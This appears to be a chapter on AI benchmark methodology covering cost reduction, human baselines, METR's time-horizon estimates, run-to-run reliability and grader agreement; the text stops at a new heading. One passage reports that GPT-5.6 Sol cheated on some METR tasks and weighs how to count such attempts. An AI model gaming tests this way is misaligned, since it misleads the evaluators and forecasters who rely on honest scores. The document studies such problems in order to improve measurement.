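Developers can reduce the cost of running a benchmark by using fewer tasks. Ndzomga tested keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, since a task that every agent passes or fails doesn't help rank them. This removed 44 to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings. With the best of the selection methods Ndzomga compared, at least nine out of ten pairs of agents stayed in the right order, even when the new agents used unfamiliar harnesses. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were less accurate. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, fell from 0.90 in the easiest test to 0.65 with unfamiliar harnesses. A smaller set of tasks may therefore be enough for a customer choosing between two agents, but a forecaster who wants to know how far AI is from saturating the benchmark needs the actual score.

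A score from a small set of tasks is also a less certain estimate of performance on similar work. If a system could do half of all such tasks, a random sample of 50 would give a score with a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. Repeating the same 50 tasks does not remove this error. For the same running cost, a developer could run 250 tasks once instead of 50 tasks five times. This would reduce the error to about 3 points, but the developer would have to build five times as many tasks.

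Developers often save money by cutting repeat runs, since this takes no new work. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran each combination of model and benchmark once, and Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of each would have cost $320,000. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, also uses a single run per model, following the original OSWorld. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that OSWorld used single runs because a run could cost thousands of dollars and because random differences should largely average out over more than 300 tasks. The averaging argument is weaker for a benchmark with 20 or 50 long tasks.

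Developers can make runs cheaper by stopping them sooner. Li and colleagues set a limit of three hours per task to limit costs and recorded progress along the way, so they could see how a shorter limit would have changed the results. Of all the successes, 42% came after the first hour. A one-hour limit would have left GPT-6 Astra in first place but moved Hunyuan hy4 from fourth to ninth. Hunyuan typically needed fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol to solve a task, but each step took more than two minutes, so the shorter limit would have penalised slow computation more than lack of ability.

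*EarlyEval* (2026) proposes stopping a run once a predictor can forecast the outcome with high confidence. It reports large savings with little change in success rates or rankings. Forecasters would still need some complete runs of each new generation of models, because the predictor could be wrong about a system that recovers from bad starts better than its predecessors.

Cheaper grading can change what the benchmark measures. Many research groups could not afford the full PaperBench benchmark, so OpenAI created a version that grades an agent's code without running it. This halves the cost of the attempts and reduces the cost of grading to $10 a paper. But the full benchmark tests whether the code reproduces a paper's results, and code that looks right may not.

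### What low cost makes possible

If a benchmark is cheap to run, developers can repeat runs and test older models. A new benchmark has no history, so forecasters have to wait for new releases to see a trend unless someone runs it on models from previous years. In the worked example, each additional model costs $25,000. At CRM-Agent-Bench's prices, the tester could add a series of older models for a few hundred dollars, not counting grading.

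Low cost also allows outsiders to check a developer's claims. Hugging Face estimates that testing six models three times each on PaperBench would cost more than $150,000, which is beyond most academic budgets. If only AI companies can afford reliable scores, the public has to rely on the companies' own measurements of their products. Burnham acknowledges a related drawback of benchmarks that need human graders. When a little-known company releases an interesting model, testers can run a cheap automatic benchmark immediately, but they would have to wait for a panel of experts to grade the model's work.

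### Whether rising costs matter

Pessimists expect benchmark costs to exceed budgets. As AI improves, useful tasks require scarcer experts to write them and more computing to run them, and timing people on long tasks is another large expense. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build an economic model of part of this argument. They assume that each increase in difficulty costs more than the last, so the cost of replacing tasks that are no longer useful rises at an increasing rate as AI advances. They do not measure that acceleration, but they do present labour-market data on how much more expert evaluators are paid.

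Their model also predicts too little investment in benchmarks. A good benchmark benefits companies, governments and the public, but its builder receives only a fraction of that benefit. A builder who receives a tenth of it will stop spending when another dollar would still produce ten dollars of benefit to society.

The other worry is that if a benchmark takes six months to build, AI may saturate it before it is finished. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI has seen this happen to many early tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark of large programming projects. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced that benchmark on 1 September 2026 with 68 unsolved conjectures. By 29 October, people or AI systems had settled 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. To avoid contamination,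 Epoch AI may eventually have to compare models on a smaller set of conjectures.

On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham and Adamczewski accepted that costs are rising but argued that measurement is also becoming more valuable, because people have more need to know what AI can do as it grows more powerful. Adamczewski said that if all other benchmarks were saturated, the team with the only unsaturated one would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggested thinking of benchmark budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. He also thought that even a benchmark already saturated on release would be useful, because it would turn a vague impression of progress into a number.

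Developers can shorten the time it takes to build a benchmark by writing many tasks in parallel. Adamczewski thought three engineers would have built MirrorCode much faster than one. AI also speeds up the work, by a factor of two in Adamczewski's very uncertain estimate.

The argument about value is a convincing reason to spend more, but it does not show who will pay. AI companies have the money and a strong interest in knowing what their systems can do, but less reason to fund tests that outsiders can run. So Esposito and Zhang's point about underinvestment still applies to public benchmarks, even if the total value of measurement keeps pace with its cost.

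Parallel work and AI assistance help less with the parts that depend on a few people's judgment. Burnham personally reviews every problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's other collection of unsolved mathematics, and finds AI poor at suggesting suitable ones. If such work made up half of a six-month project and AI doubled the speed of the rest, the project would still take four and a half months.

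Burnham advises releasing a few hard tasks early, seeing how AI does, and continuing only if the tasks remain difficult. This reduces the risk of spending months on a benchmark that is obsolete when it appears. But an early score from ten tasks could have a standard error of 16 percentage points, so developers can use it to tell whether AI is far from solving the benchmark or close to it, but little more.

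## Human baselines

Paying people to attempt a benchmark's tasks adds to its cost, especially when the tasks are long. Forecasters use successful attempts to show that a task is possible, and people's scores to show what "human level" means on the benchmark. They use people's times to measure the length of each task, which they need to calculate a time horizon.

A benchmark can serve one of these purposes and fail at the others. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, was solved by at least two people within two attempts, which is good evidence that the tasks are possible. Its makers therefore credit a human panel with a score of 100%. But Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault point out in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* that the average participant solved only 66% of the puzzles they attempted. Participants had limited time, earned money for correct answers and lost nothing by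 skipping, so they probably avoided puzzles that looked hard. If so, the average over all puzzles would be below 66%. An AI that scored 70% would do better than the average participant but fall well short of the panel's score.

Every task in SWE-bench Verified comes with a human solution, and engineers have estimated how long each would take, but there is no record of how often people succeed when given the same instructions as the AI. RE-Bench does record people's scores, but all of its tasks have the same eight-hour limit, so it can't show how AI performance changes with task length.

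### How METR times people

METR's time horizons depend on the most extensive set of human task times in this field. *Bounty*, METR's public call for new tasks, describes the person whose time should count: a decent engineer who knows the programming language and the usual tools but did not write the code and is not an expert in the failing part.

The people METR hired for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR advertised this kind of work in *Contractor Software Engineers*, offering $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour, and judged applicants on a sample task rather than their credentials.

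METR assigned these baseliners to tasks that suited their expertise. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. Most of the longer tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. On these, baseliners had to reach a target score without AI tools. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task and gave bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

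METR calculated a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. For two times, the geometric mean is the square root of their product. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR chose the geometric mean because some people take several times as long as others, and because it predicted AI performance better than the ordinary average did. METR (2026) estimates that using ordinary averages would increase task lengths by about 25%.

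Two groups of tasks needed other methods. On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could and were allowed to use AI tools. METR counted every RE-Bench task as eight hours long and set the AI's pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. For its 66 tiny tasks, METR timed its own employees with a special web application, because its usual set-up can add tens of seconds to a two-second task.

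METR's 2025 paper used more than 800 human baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. METR measured completion times for 148 of the 169 tasks and estimated the other 21.

When METR later expanded its suite to 228 tasks, it increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for 6 of the earlier 14 (43%), but for only 5 of the 31 (16%). These long tasks now matter most for measuring the best systems, since METR estimated in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours.

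### Which way the biases push

If a task's measured length is too short or too long, the estimated time horizons of the systems that can do it will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Leaving out failed attempts, as METR did, makes tasks look shorter. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein explained that people failed because they had never used an important tool, because they got bored, or because the test infrastructure broke. METR left failures out because failures like these are weak evidence of how long a task takes. But some people who fail would have succeeded with more time. Suppose two people finish a task in four and six hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR's method gives a length of 4.9 hours. If the third person would have finished in 12 hours, including that time would raise the length to 6.6 hours. METR expects this bias to be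 largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed.

Rein mentioned survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, as an alternative. It would treat the third person's attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours. He thought METR would need many more attempts per task to use the failures well.

METR's bonuses probably made the problem worse. A baseliner facing a difficult task could earn more by guessing quickly, or by giving up and moving to an easier one. This removed slow finishers from the average, which made tasks look shorter and AI less capable. It also lowered the human success rate, which makes AI look more capable in any direct comparison with people. METR calculated a 50% time horizon of only about an hour and a half for the baseliners, although they could have been paid for eight hours. METR considers this figure artificially low.

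The effect of baseliners' expertise depends on the milestone. METR's contracted baseliners are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, so an AI's horizon would be longer if average engineers set the times. But engineers at a leading AI company may be faster than METR's baseliners. For a milestone about replacing those engineers, the baseliners' times may be too long, which would overstate the AI's horizon.

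Choosing people with the right expertise also affects what task length measures. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, objected that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation might take the same few minutes for people who know how, even though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure because other benchmarks already cover it. He hoped that task length would more closely reflect the number of actions a task requires. That is a sensible aim for tracking progress toward long projects, but two tasks of the same length can then differ greatly in difficulty.

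People who don't know the code take longer to finish a task, which makes the task look longer and AI more capable. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. METR's benchmark tasks require less background knowledge, but unfamiliarity still slows baseliners down. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

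Estimates of how long a task takes people can be too high or too low. METR had contractors do six SWE-bench Verified tasks to check the estimates for that benchmark. Engineers had estimated that four of the tasks would take less than 15 minutes each, and METR used 3.9 minutes as a typical value for that group. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Engineers had estimated one to four hours for each of the other two tasks, and the contractors averaged 132 minutes on them, close to METR's typical value of 120. The estimates assumed some familiarity with the code, which may explain part of the difference on the easy tasks.

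Six tasks is a very small sample, but the pattern matches the AI results, since low estimates for easy tasks reduce weaker models' horizons the most. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of less than a minute on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's own tasks. The stronger o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes, respectively.

The time estimates for METR's longest tasks are probably too high. METR (2026) examined tasks with several timings, and tasks with both an estimate and a timing. It concluded that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, many of the tasks at the top of the scale are there because someone overestimated them. A task listed at 20 hours may take 10. These overestimates inflate the horizons of the best models, because those horizons depend most on the longest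 tasks.

METR tried two ways of correcting for this. The first was to cap every task at eight hours, which reduced the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. The second was to add random errors to the task lengths, see how much the horizons grew, and extrapolate back to lengths with no errors. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, since adding errors of about the existing size sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

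METR has therefore given reasons to think its longest task lengths are too short and reasons to think they are too long, and both biases can be present at once. But leaving out failures directly affects only the tasks that people attempted, and 26 of the 31 longest tasks have no measured times. Overestimation may well be the larger problem for the longest tasks, though only more timings could settle this.

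### Comparing AI with people at the same task length

METR's time horizon measures task length by how long people take, but it doesn't account for how often they succeed. The threshold is a 50% AI success rate, whatever the human success rate is on tasks of the same length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a 2026 forum post, proposes using the longest task length at which an AI succeeds more often than METR's human baseliners.

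To find this length, the post uses the curves METR fitted to AI and human success rates. In each curve, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) change in a straight line with the logarithm of task length, *t*:

log-odds of success = *a* + *b* × log(*t*)

The slope *b* is negative because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The AI and human curves cross where

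log(*t*) = (*a*<sub>human</sub> − *a*<sub>AI</sub>) / (*b*<sub>AI</sub> − *b*<sub>human</sub>)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the baseliners. Its success rate fell faster with task length than theirs did, so it was more reliable than they were only on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours. The length at which models and baseliners were equally reliable had doubled every 1.9 months across successive models, while the 50% horizon had doubled every 6.8 months.

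Then METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's slope was −0.40, almost the same as the human slope of −0.38, so the denominator was close to zero. The formula gave a crossing point of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking this number literally, because tiny errors in either slope change it enormously. At such lengths, both curves also predict almost no chance of success.

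METR's human curve gives people a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task. The post recalculated the results assuming that people with better incentives would do better. The table also shows when AI was projected to become more reliable than people at every task length, based on a trend fitted before the Claude Opus 4.5 results.

| Human success rate at 16 hours | Crossing point for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 | AI ahead at every length |
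|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's curve) | 440 minutes | 444 billion minutes | September 2026 |
| 50% (assumed) | 39.4 minutes | 35.9 minutes | December 2026 |
| 80% (assumed) | not given | not given | April 2027 |

If people were a little over twice as likely to succeed on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's crossing point would fall by a factor of 12 billion, and the model would drop slightly behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The projected dates would move by only a few months, but they depend on fitting a steeply accelerating curve to a small number of models.

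Faster human work would matter much less. If better-paid people took half as long on every task but succeeded equally often, every crossing point and every 50% horizon would halve, but the doubling times would stay the same.

The post makes a fair point about the 50% standard, which nobody derived from human performance. METR's human curve implies that people would succeed at only about 3% of month-long versions of the tasks in its suite, so an AI could match people and still fall far short of 50%. But the 3% figure is an extrapolation from tasks that take less than a day, done by contractors who could quit whenever another task looked more profitable. An employee with a month-long project usually has to finish it and can ask colleagues for help. The proposed measure also depends heavily on human failures, the part of the data that METR trusts least.

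### People who use AI, and tasks nobody has solved

Most of METR's timings come from people working without AI, but many engineers now use it every day. Whether a baseline should include AI help depends on the milestone. The Automated Coder milestone involves a choice between human engineers and AI, so forecasters need to know what people can do without AI. An employer deciding whether an engineer still adds anything needs to compare AI alone with an engineer who uses AI.

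Allowing AI help also changes the scale. If a task took eight hours in 2024 and takes two hours with the tools of 2026, an AI that can do it has a horizon of either eight hours or two, depending on when someone timed the task. Horizons could then stop growing even as AI improved, because the tools would also make people faster. Benchmark builders can avoid this by banning AI or by fixing the set of AI tools people may use. But a ban may become less realistic as engineers lose practice at working without AI. METR allowed AI tools on RE-Bench, and according to the 2025 paper, human scores may be too high as a result, which would make the AI systems look worse by comparison.

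If nobody has solved a task, a score of zero might mean that the task is hard, that its instructions are incomplete, or that it is impossible. Forecasters then don't know the highest attainable score, so they can't tell how far a system is from saturation. For the 2025 paper, METR checked that at least one person had completed each task, which showed that the tasks were possible. Many of these people were METR staff or worked under looser conditions, so METR did not count their times as baselines.

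Benchmark builders can drop tasks that people fail. METR started with 71 tiny tasks and removed those that more than one baseliner got wrong, leaving 66. This is a reasonable way to find faulty questions when each takes a few seconds. People often fail long tasks, so the same rule would remove many of the hardest ones and the benchmark would saturate too early.

Builders can also keep a task and estimate its length, as METR researchers do when no baseliner completes it, sometimes after consulting an expert. One of the hardest tasks Rein described is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, a program that turns data into a short code. He thought METR had only an estimate for it. The task requires specialist knowledge of published attacks, so the estimate depends on whom the researcher imagines doing it.

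Some benchmarks have no scale for task length. MirrorCode lacks human baselines, and the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős were unsolved when the benchmark appeared. An AI that settles one of those conjectures has done something no person had done, but there is no human completion time from which to calculate a time horizon.

### Reporting human results

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault recommend that benchmark builders publish the full range of human scores, along with how they chose the participants and from which population. Where that is impractical, they ask builders at a minimum to report results for two or more people or groups of different ability, say honestly where those people stand in the wider range, and test people and AI under conditions that are as similar as possible. They criticise METR for reporting a single time for each task, since readers can't tell whose time it represents.

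A sample that represents the whole population would be of little use for software engineering. As a guest on AXRP pointed out, timing random people would reveal little about work they never do. Comparing experienced contractors who are new to the code with employees who maintain it would be more useful. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* makes a partial version of this comparison by repeating its analysis with the fastest time for each task and then with the slowest, using only tasks that had at least two timings. Its results largely held.

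For long tasks, benchmark builders should also publish the failed attempts, with how long each person worked and why they stopped. Other researchers could then treat someone who gave up after 20 minutes differently from someone who ran out of time after eight hours.

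## Test-retest reliability

A benchmark has high test-retest reliability if a system's score barely changes when it takes the test again under the same conditions. Scores can vary because language models generate text partly at random. An agent may start a programming task with a different approach each time, and an early choice can determine whether it succeeds.

If one model's score can vary by eight points between runs, a new model's five-point lead over it may be due to chance. Reliability is easier to measure for AI than for people, who remember the questions, because a tester can restart a model from the same state as often as the budget allows.

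### What repeat runs can and cannot fix

Suppose an AI system passes 62.5% of all tasks of a certain kind with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, so its average success rate is 60%. A developer builds a benchmark of 50 such tasks in about the same proportions, with 31 that the system usually passes and 19 that it usually fails.

If a benchmark has 50 tasks, and a system has a 90% chance of passing some and a 10% chance of passing the rest, then in any one run it will fail a few tasks it usually passes and pass a few it usually fails. The variance of a single result is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of passing, so it is 0.09 for both kinds of task. The standard error of the score is the square root of 0.09/50, or 4.2 percentage points, so about 95% of runs will give a score within 8 points of the average. Running every task five times and averaging the results reduces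 this margin to about 4 points.

These margins apply only to the same 50 tasks. Another random sample of 50 might contain 35 tasks that the system usually passes, or 27. For a random sample of tasks, the variance of the score is

variance = (*B* + *W* / *k*) / *n*

where *n* is the number of tasks and *k* is the number of runs per task. *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 here, and *B* is the variance of the success probabilities across tasks, which is 0.15. Extra runs reduce only the part that depends on *W*, while extra tasks reduce both parts. The table gives the 95% margins in percentage points.

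| Design | Total runs | Margin for the same tasks | Margin for all tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 run each | 50 | ±8.3 | ±13.6 |
| 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 250 | ±3.7 | ±11.4 |
| 50 tasks, 20 runs each | 1,000 | ±1.9 | ±10.9 |
| 250 tasks, 1 run each | 250 | ±3.7 | ±6.1 |

Even with unlimited repeats, the margin for the wider population would stay at about ±11 points.

Repeats are more useful for comparing two systems, because both take the same tasks and both benefit if those tasks happen to be easy. But each system's score still varies from run to run. If both vary as much as the system in the example, the difference between them has a margin of error of about ±12 points with one run of each and about ±5 with five.

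An average can also hide inconsistency. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out that an agent that sometimes fails may be unacceptable even if its average score is high. In five attempts at each task, the system in the example would pass only 37% of the tasks every time but 78% at least once. An employer who wants to hand over work without checking it would care about the 37%.

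### Graders and errors that repeat

When people or AI judges grade the work, some of the variation in scores may come from the grading. Testers can measure this by having several graders mark the same output, without running the AI again. The percentage of cases in which they agree can be misleading, however. Two graders who each pass 90% of the work at random would agree 82% of the time. Chance-corrected statistics allow for this:

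corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the same two graders agreed 90% of the time, their corrected agreement would be only 0.44.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban chose the papers to cover known types of failure, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole. Many agent benchmarks avoid the problem by using a single program as the grader. A deterministic program always gives the same mark to the same output, but that mark may be wrong.

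An error that recurs in every run does not lower a benchmark's test-retest reliability. If a test rejects correct solutions, as some in SWE-bench Verified do, it will reject them each time. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks, and such an agent would presumably get the same score on every run. In another study, a language model played the customer in a set of retail tasks, and agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model was used. A tester who always used the same model as the customer would not see this difference.

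### A benchmark that tested itself

Few benchmark papers measure these sources of error separately, but Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. Their benchmark has 240 tasks in which an agent works in a small team and a scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by pressing the agent to take an unsafe shortcut. They tested 18 models, six of them also at a higher reasoning setting, which gave 24 sets of scores. They ran each test three times with different seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

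Scores from different seeds had a correlation of at least 0.98, but only 80% of the individual tests gave the same verdict in all three runs.

These figures are compatible. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, the chance that three runs do not all agree is 3*p*(1 − *p*). Disagreement in 20% of tests therefore implies that *p*(1 − *p*) averages about 0.067. With roughly 200 tasks, one run of the whole benchmark has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 24 scores range from 19.1 to 82.2, with a standard deviation of about 17 points, so errors of this size barely affect their order and imply a correlation of about 0.99 between runs.

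Forecasters, however, mostly compare the best few systems, whose scores are much closer together. At their default settings, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.6 and GPT-6 Astra 76.5, each with a 95% margin of 3.5 points. In a group of models whose true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same run-to-run variation would lower the correlation to about 0.55. A correlation calculated across strong and weak models together is therefore little help in judging whether the benchmark can distinguish the best systems, and the standard error in points is more useful.

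Changing the tasks affected scores more than changing the seed. Wu and colleagues kept 80 tasks private, and models' scores on these differed from their scores on the 160 public tasks by 2.7 points on average. They also tested whether 40 of the public tasks could replace all 160. When they chose the 40 using half of the 24 rows and tested them on the other half, the average error was 3.4 points, compared with 3.7 for 40 random tasks.

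Two AI judges labelled more than 51,000 of the agents' messages and agreed on 81% of them. Agreement ranged from 67% in tasks about taking over another model's flawed work to 96% in tasks about taking the initiative. The labels determine how the scripted teammate replies, so a wrong label can change the outcome even though a program checks the final result. People who labelled 40 of the messages disagreed with the judges on seven, and in two of those cases the judges' label had led to a pass.

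The researchers also read all 315 failed runs in two of the benchmark's eight categories and found that grading errors had caused 19 of the failures. They corrected these before calculating the scores. Reading failed runs can catch grading errors that would recur in repeat runs.

The benchmark scores each model only on tasks that it can do alone. A remaining weakness is that Wu and colleagues ran this qualifying test just once, so luck affects which tasks count. The choice of tasks probably matters little for the overall scores. When Wu and colleagues estimated how each model would have done on the tasks it failed to qualify for, no score changed by more than 3.9 points.

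### Choices outside the model

Repeating a test under the same conditions can't show how much those conditions affect the score. El Filali and Bedar argue that the prompt format, the model's settings and the environment are part of what a benchmark measures. Even the spacing of the text can change some models' scores substantially. In agent benchmarks, the instructions may leave out a file path that the grader requires, so the result depends partly on whether the agent guesses it.

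The harness can have a much larger effect. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model saturates ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, also tested Astra with the standard harness it uses to compare models from different companies, and Astra scored 62.7%. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps available as it works.

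Which score a forecaster should use depends on the question. Measuring a trend requires running every model in the same harness, since otherwise better software around the model would look like a better model, and this favours the 62.7% score. But a company trying to automate its work will use the best harness available, so 99.9% may be a better guide to what Astra can do in practice. A score of 99.9% leaves later models almost no room to improve, though, while 62.7% leaves plenty. More runs would make each score more precise but wouldn't bring the two closer together.

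METR faced a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, because the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours under the strictest of three rules for counting cheating, 71 hours under another and more than 270 hours under the most lenient. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, which may be false, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. A tester can also discard the attempt, but if models cheat most on hard tasks, this removes much of the evidence about what they can't do.

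In March 2026, METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so the two higher figures are probably extrapolations. They are 6 and 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider its results for this model robust. A forecaster who quotes any of the three figures also needs to state the rule.

### METR's confidence intervals

METR calculates a 95% confidence interval for each time horizon by resampling its data. The tasks in its early 2026 suite fell into about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model typically attempted each task eight times. METR draws families at random with replacement, then draws tasks from those families, then draws attempts at those tasks, and fits a curve to the result to get a time horizon. It repeats this many times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

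The program resamples both tasks and attempts, so the interval reflects both run-to-run variation and the luck of which tasks METR had. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

The intervals have widened as models have approached the limits of the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. If a random sample leaves out most of those failures, the estimated horizon becomes very long. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are far fewer very long tasks than short ones.

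A handful of tasks can therefore change the estimate substantially. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left these out, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, including one on which Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and Claude Opus 4.5 never had. METR suspects that the drop reflects the influence of a few tasks rather than contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

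The intervals leave out any error in METR's task lengths or in the shape of its curve. The curve assumes that models almost never fail very short tasks, but they occasionally do, which makes the fitted curve too shallow. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Claude Opus 4.6, the curve became steeper and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Most of these alternatives stayed inside the published intervals, but partly because the intervals are wide.

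Some errors in the scale would also recur for every model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lee's list puts GPT-4 at 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024, so some of that growth may have required less improvement than it seems.

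### Fourteen tasks and the 2025 trend

The online post *How to game the METR plot* objects that people drew large conclusions from very few tasks. During 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. One extra success among those 14 raises the success rate on them by 7 percentage points.

The post uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to show how this affects a horizon. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. There were only six tasks lasting two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and the model failed them all, which lowered the whole curve. The post suggests that Anthropic was holding back on cybersecurity for safety reasons, in which case the failures are weak evidence of how well the model does long tasks in general.

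It also argues that companies could raise their models' horizons by training on the kinds of task in the suite, whose descriptions are public. They could do this unintentionally, since cybersecurity and machine learning are commercial priorities. More repeat runs would not reveal this problem, because the model really would be better at those tasks.

The post's other argument, that METR's curve almost guarantees an exponential trend, did not hold up well. A METR employee replied with results from a different curve that still showed exponential growth. He attributed this growth to tasks spread across a logarithmic range of lengths and to raw scores that had risen at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated each model's horizon using mainly tasks of similar length, and found somewhat wider intervals but a similar trend. The post's author then conceded that the choice of curve probably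 didn't matter, but still worried that METR's tasks overlapped with companies' training priorities.

The shortage of tasks matters much more when measuring growth over short periods than over long ones. The horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, doubling every 4.7 months on average. If GPT-4's figure is right, the low and high ends of Claude Opus 4.6's interval would give doubling times of 5.5 and 3.5 months, both of which imply rapid growth. Growth over the two months between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 is far less clear. GPT-5.2's horizon was about 6 hours, half of Claude Opus 4.6's, but the low end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval is below 6 hours. The Lee article concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact.

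That comparison somewhat overstates the uncertainty. Models tend to fail the same tasks, so the differences between them are a little more certain than their separate intervals suggest. But a flaw in the shared tasks also affects every model's result. If the 14 tasks were unusually easy to train for, the measured horizons of all the leading 2025 models would be too long, and progress that year would look faster than it was. Readers can't detect this error by comparing intervals, because METR calculates each model's interval separately.

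A main author on METR's time-horizon paper accepts much of this criticism. Writing for METR, he says that he doesn't know whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. He stands by the long-run slope, which is based on horizons spanning several orders of magnitude. This is a reasonable view of what the data can support, but forecasters often want to know whether the latest model has broken the trend, which is what he warns against inferring.

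He is more sceptical that high reliability can be measured. Measuring a time horizon at a 99% success rate would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect system could score only 98%, so its estimated 99% horizon would be zero every time the test was run.

METR has since extended its suite, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The earlier suite had no tasks that long. The difference between 3.6 months and earlier estimates of about four is small compared with the range of doubling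 times consistent with one model's interval, which runs from 3.5 to 5.5 months.

The update also includes more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged the designs, so agreement between graders matters. The researchers found none of the designs useful. If every model fails every time, the results are perfectly repeatable but cannot show which model came closest.

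## Continuous scoring

Continuous scoring matters most for long tasks, because a system may improve a lot before it can finish one. But some continuous scores don't reflect that improvement.

### Four kinds of continuous score

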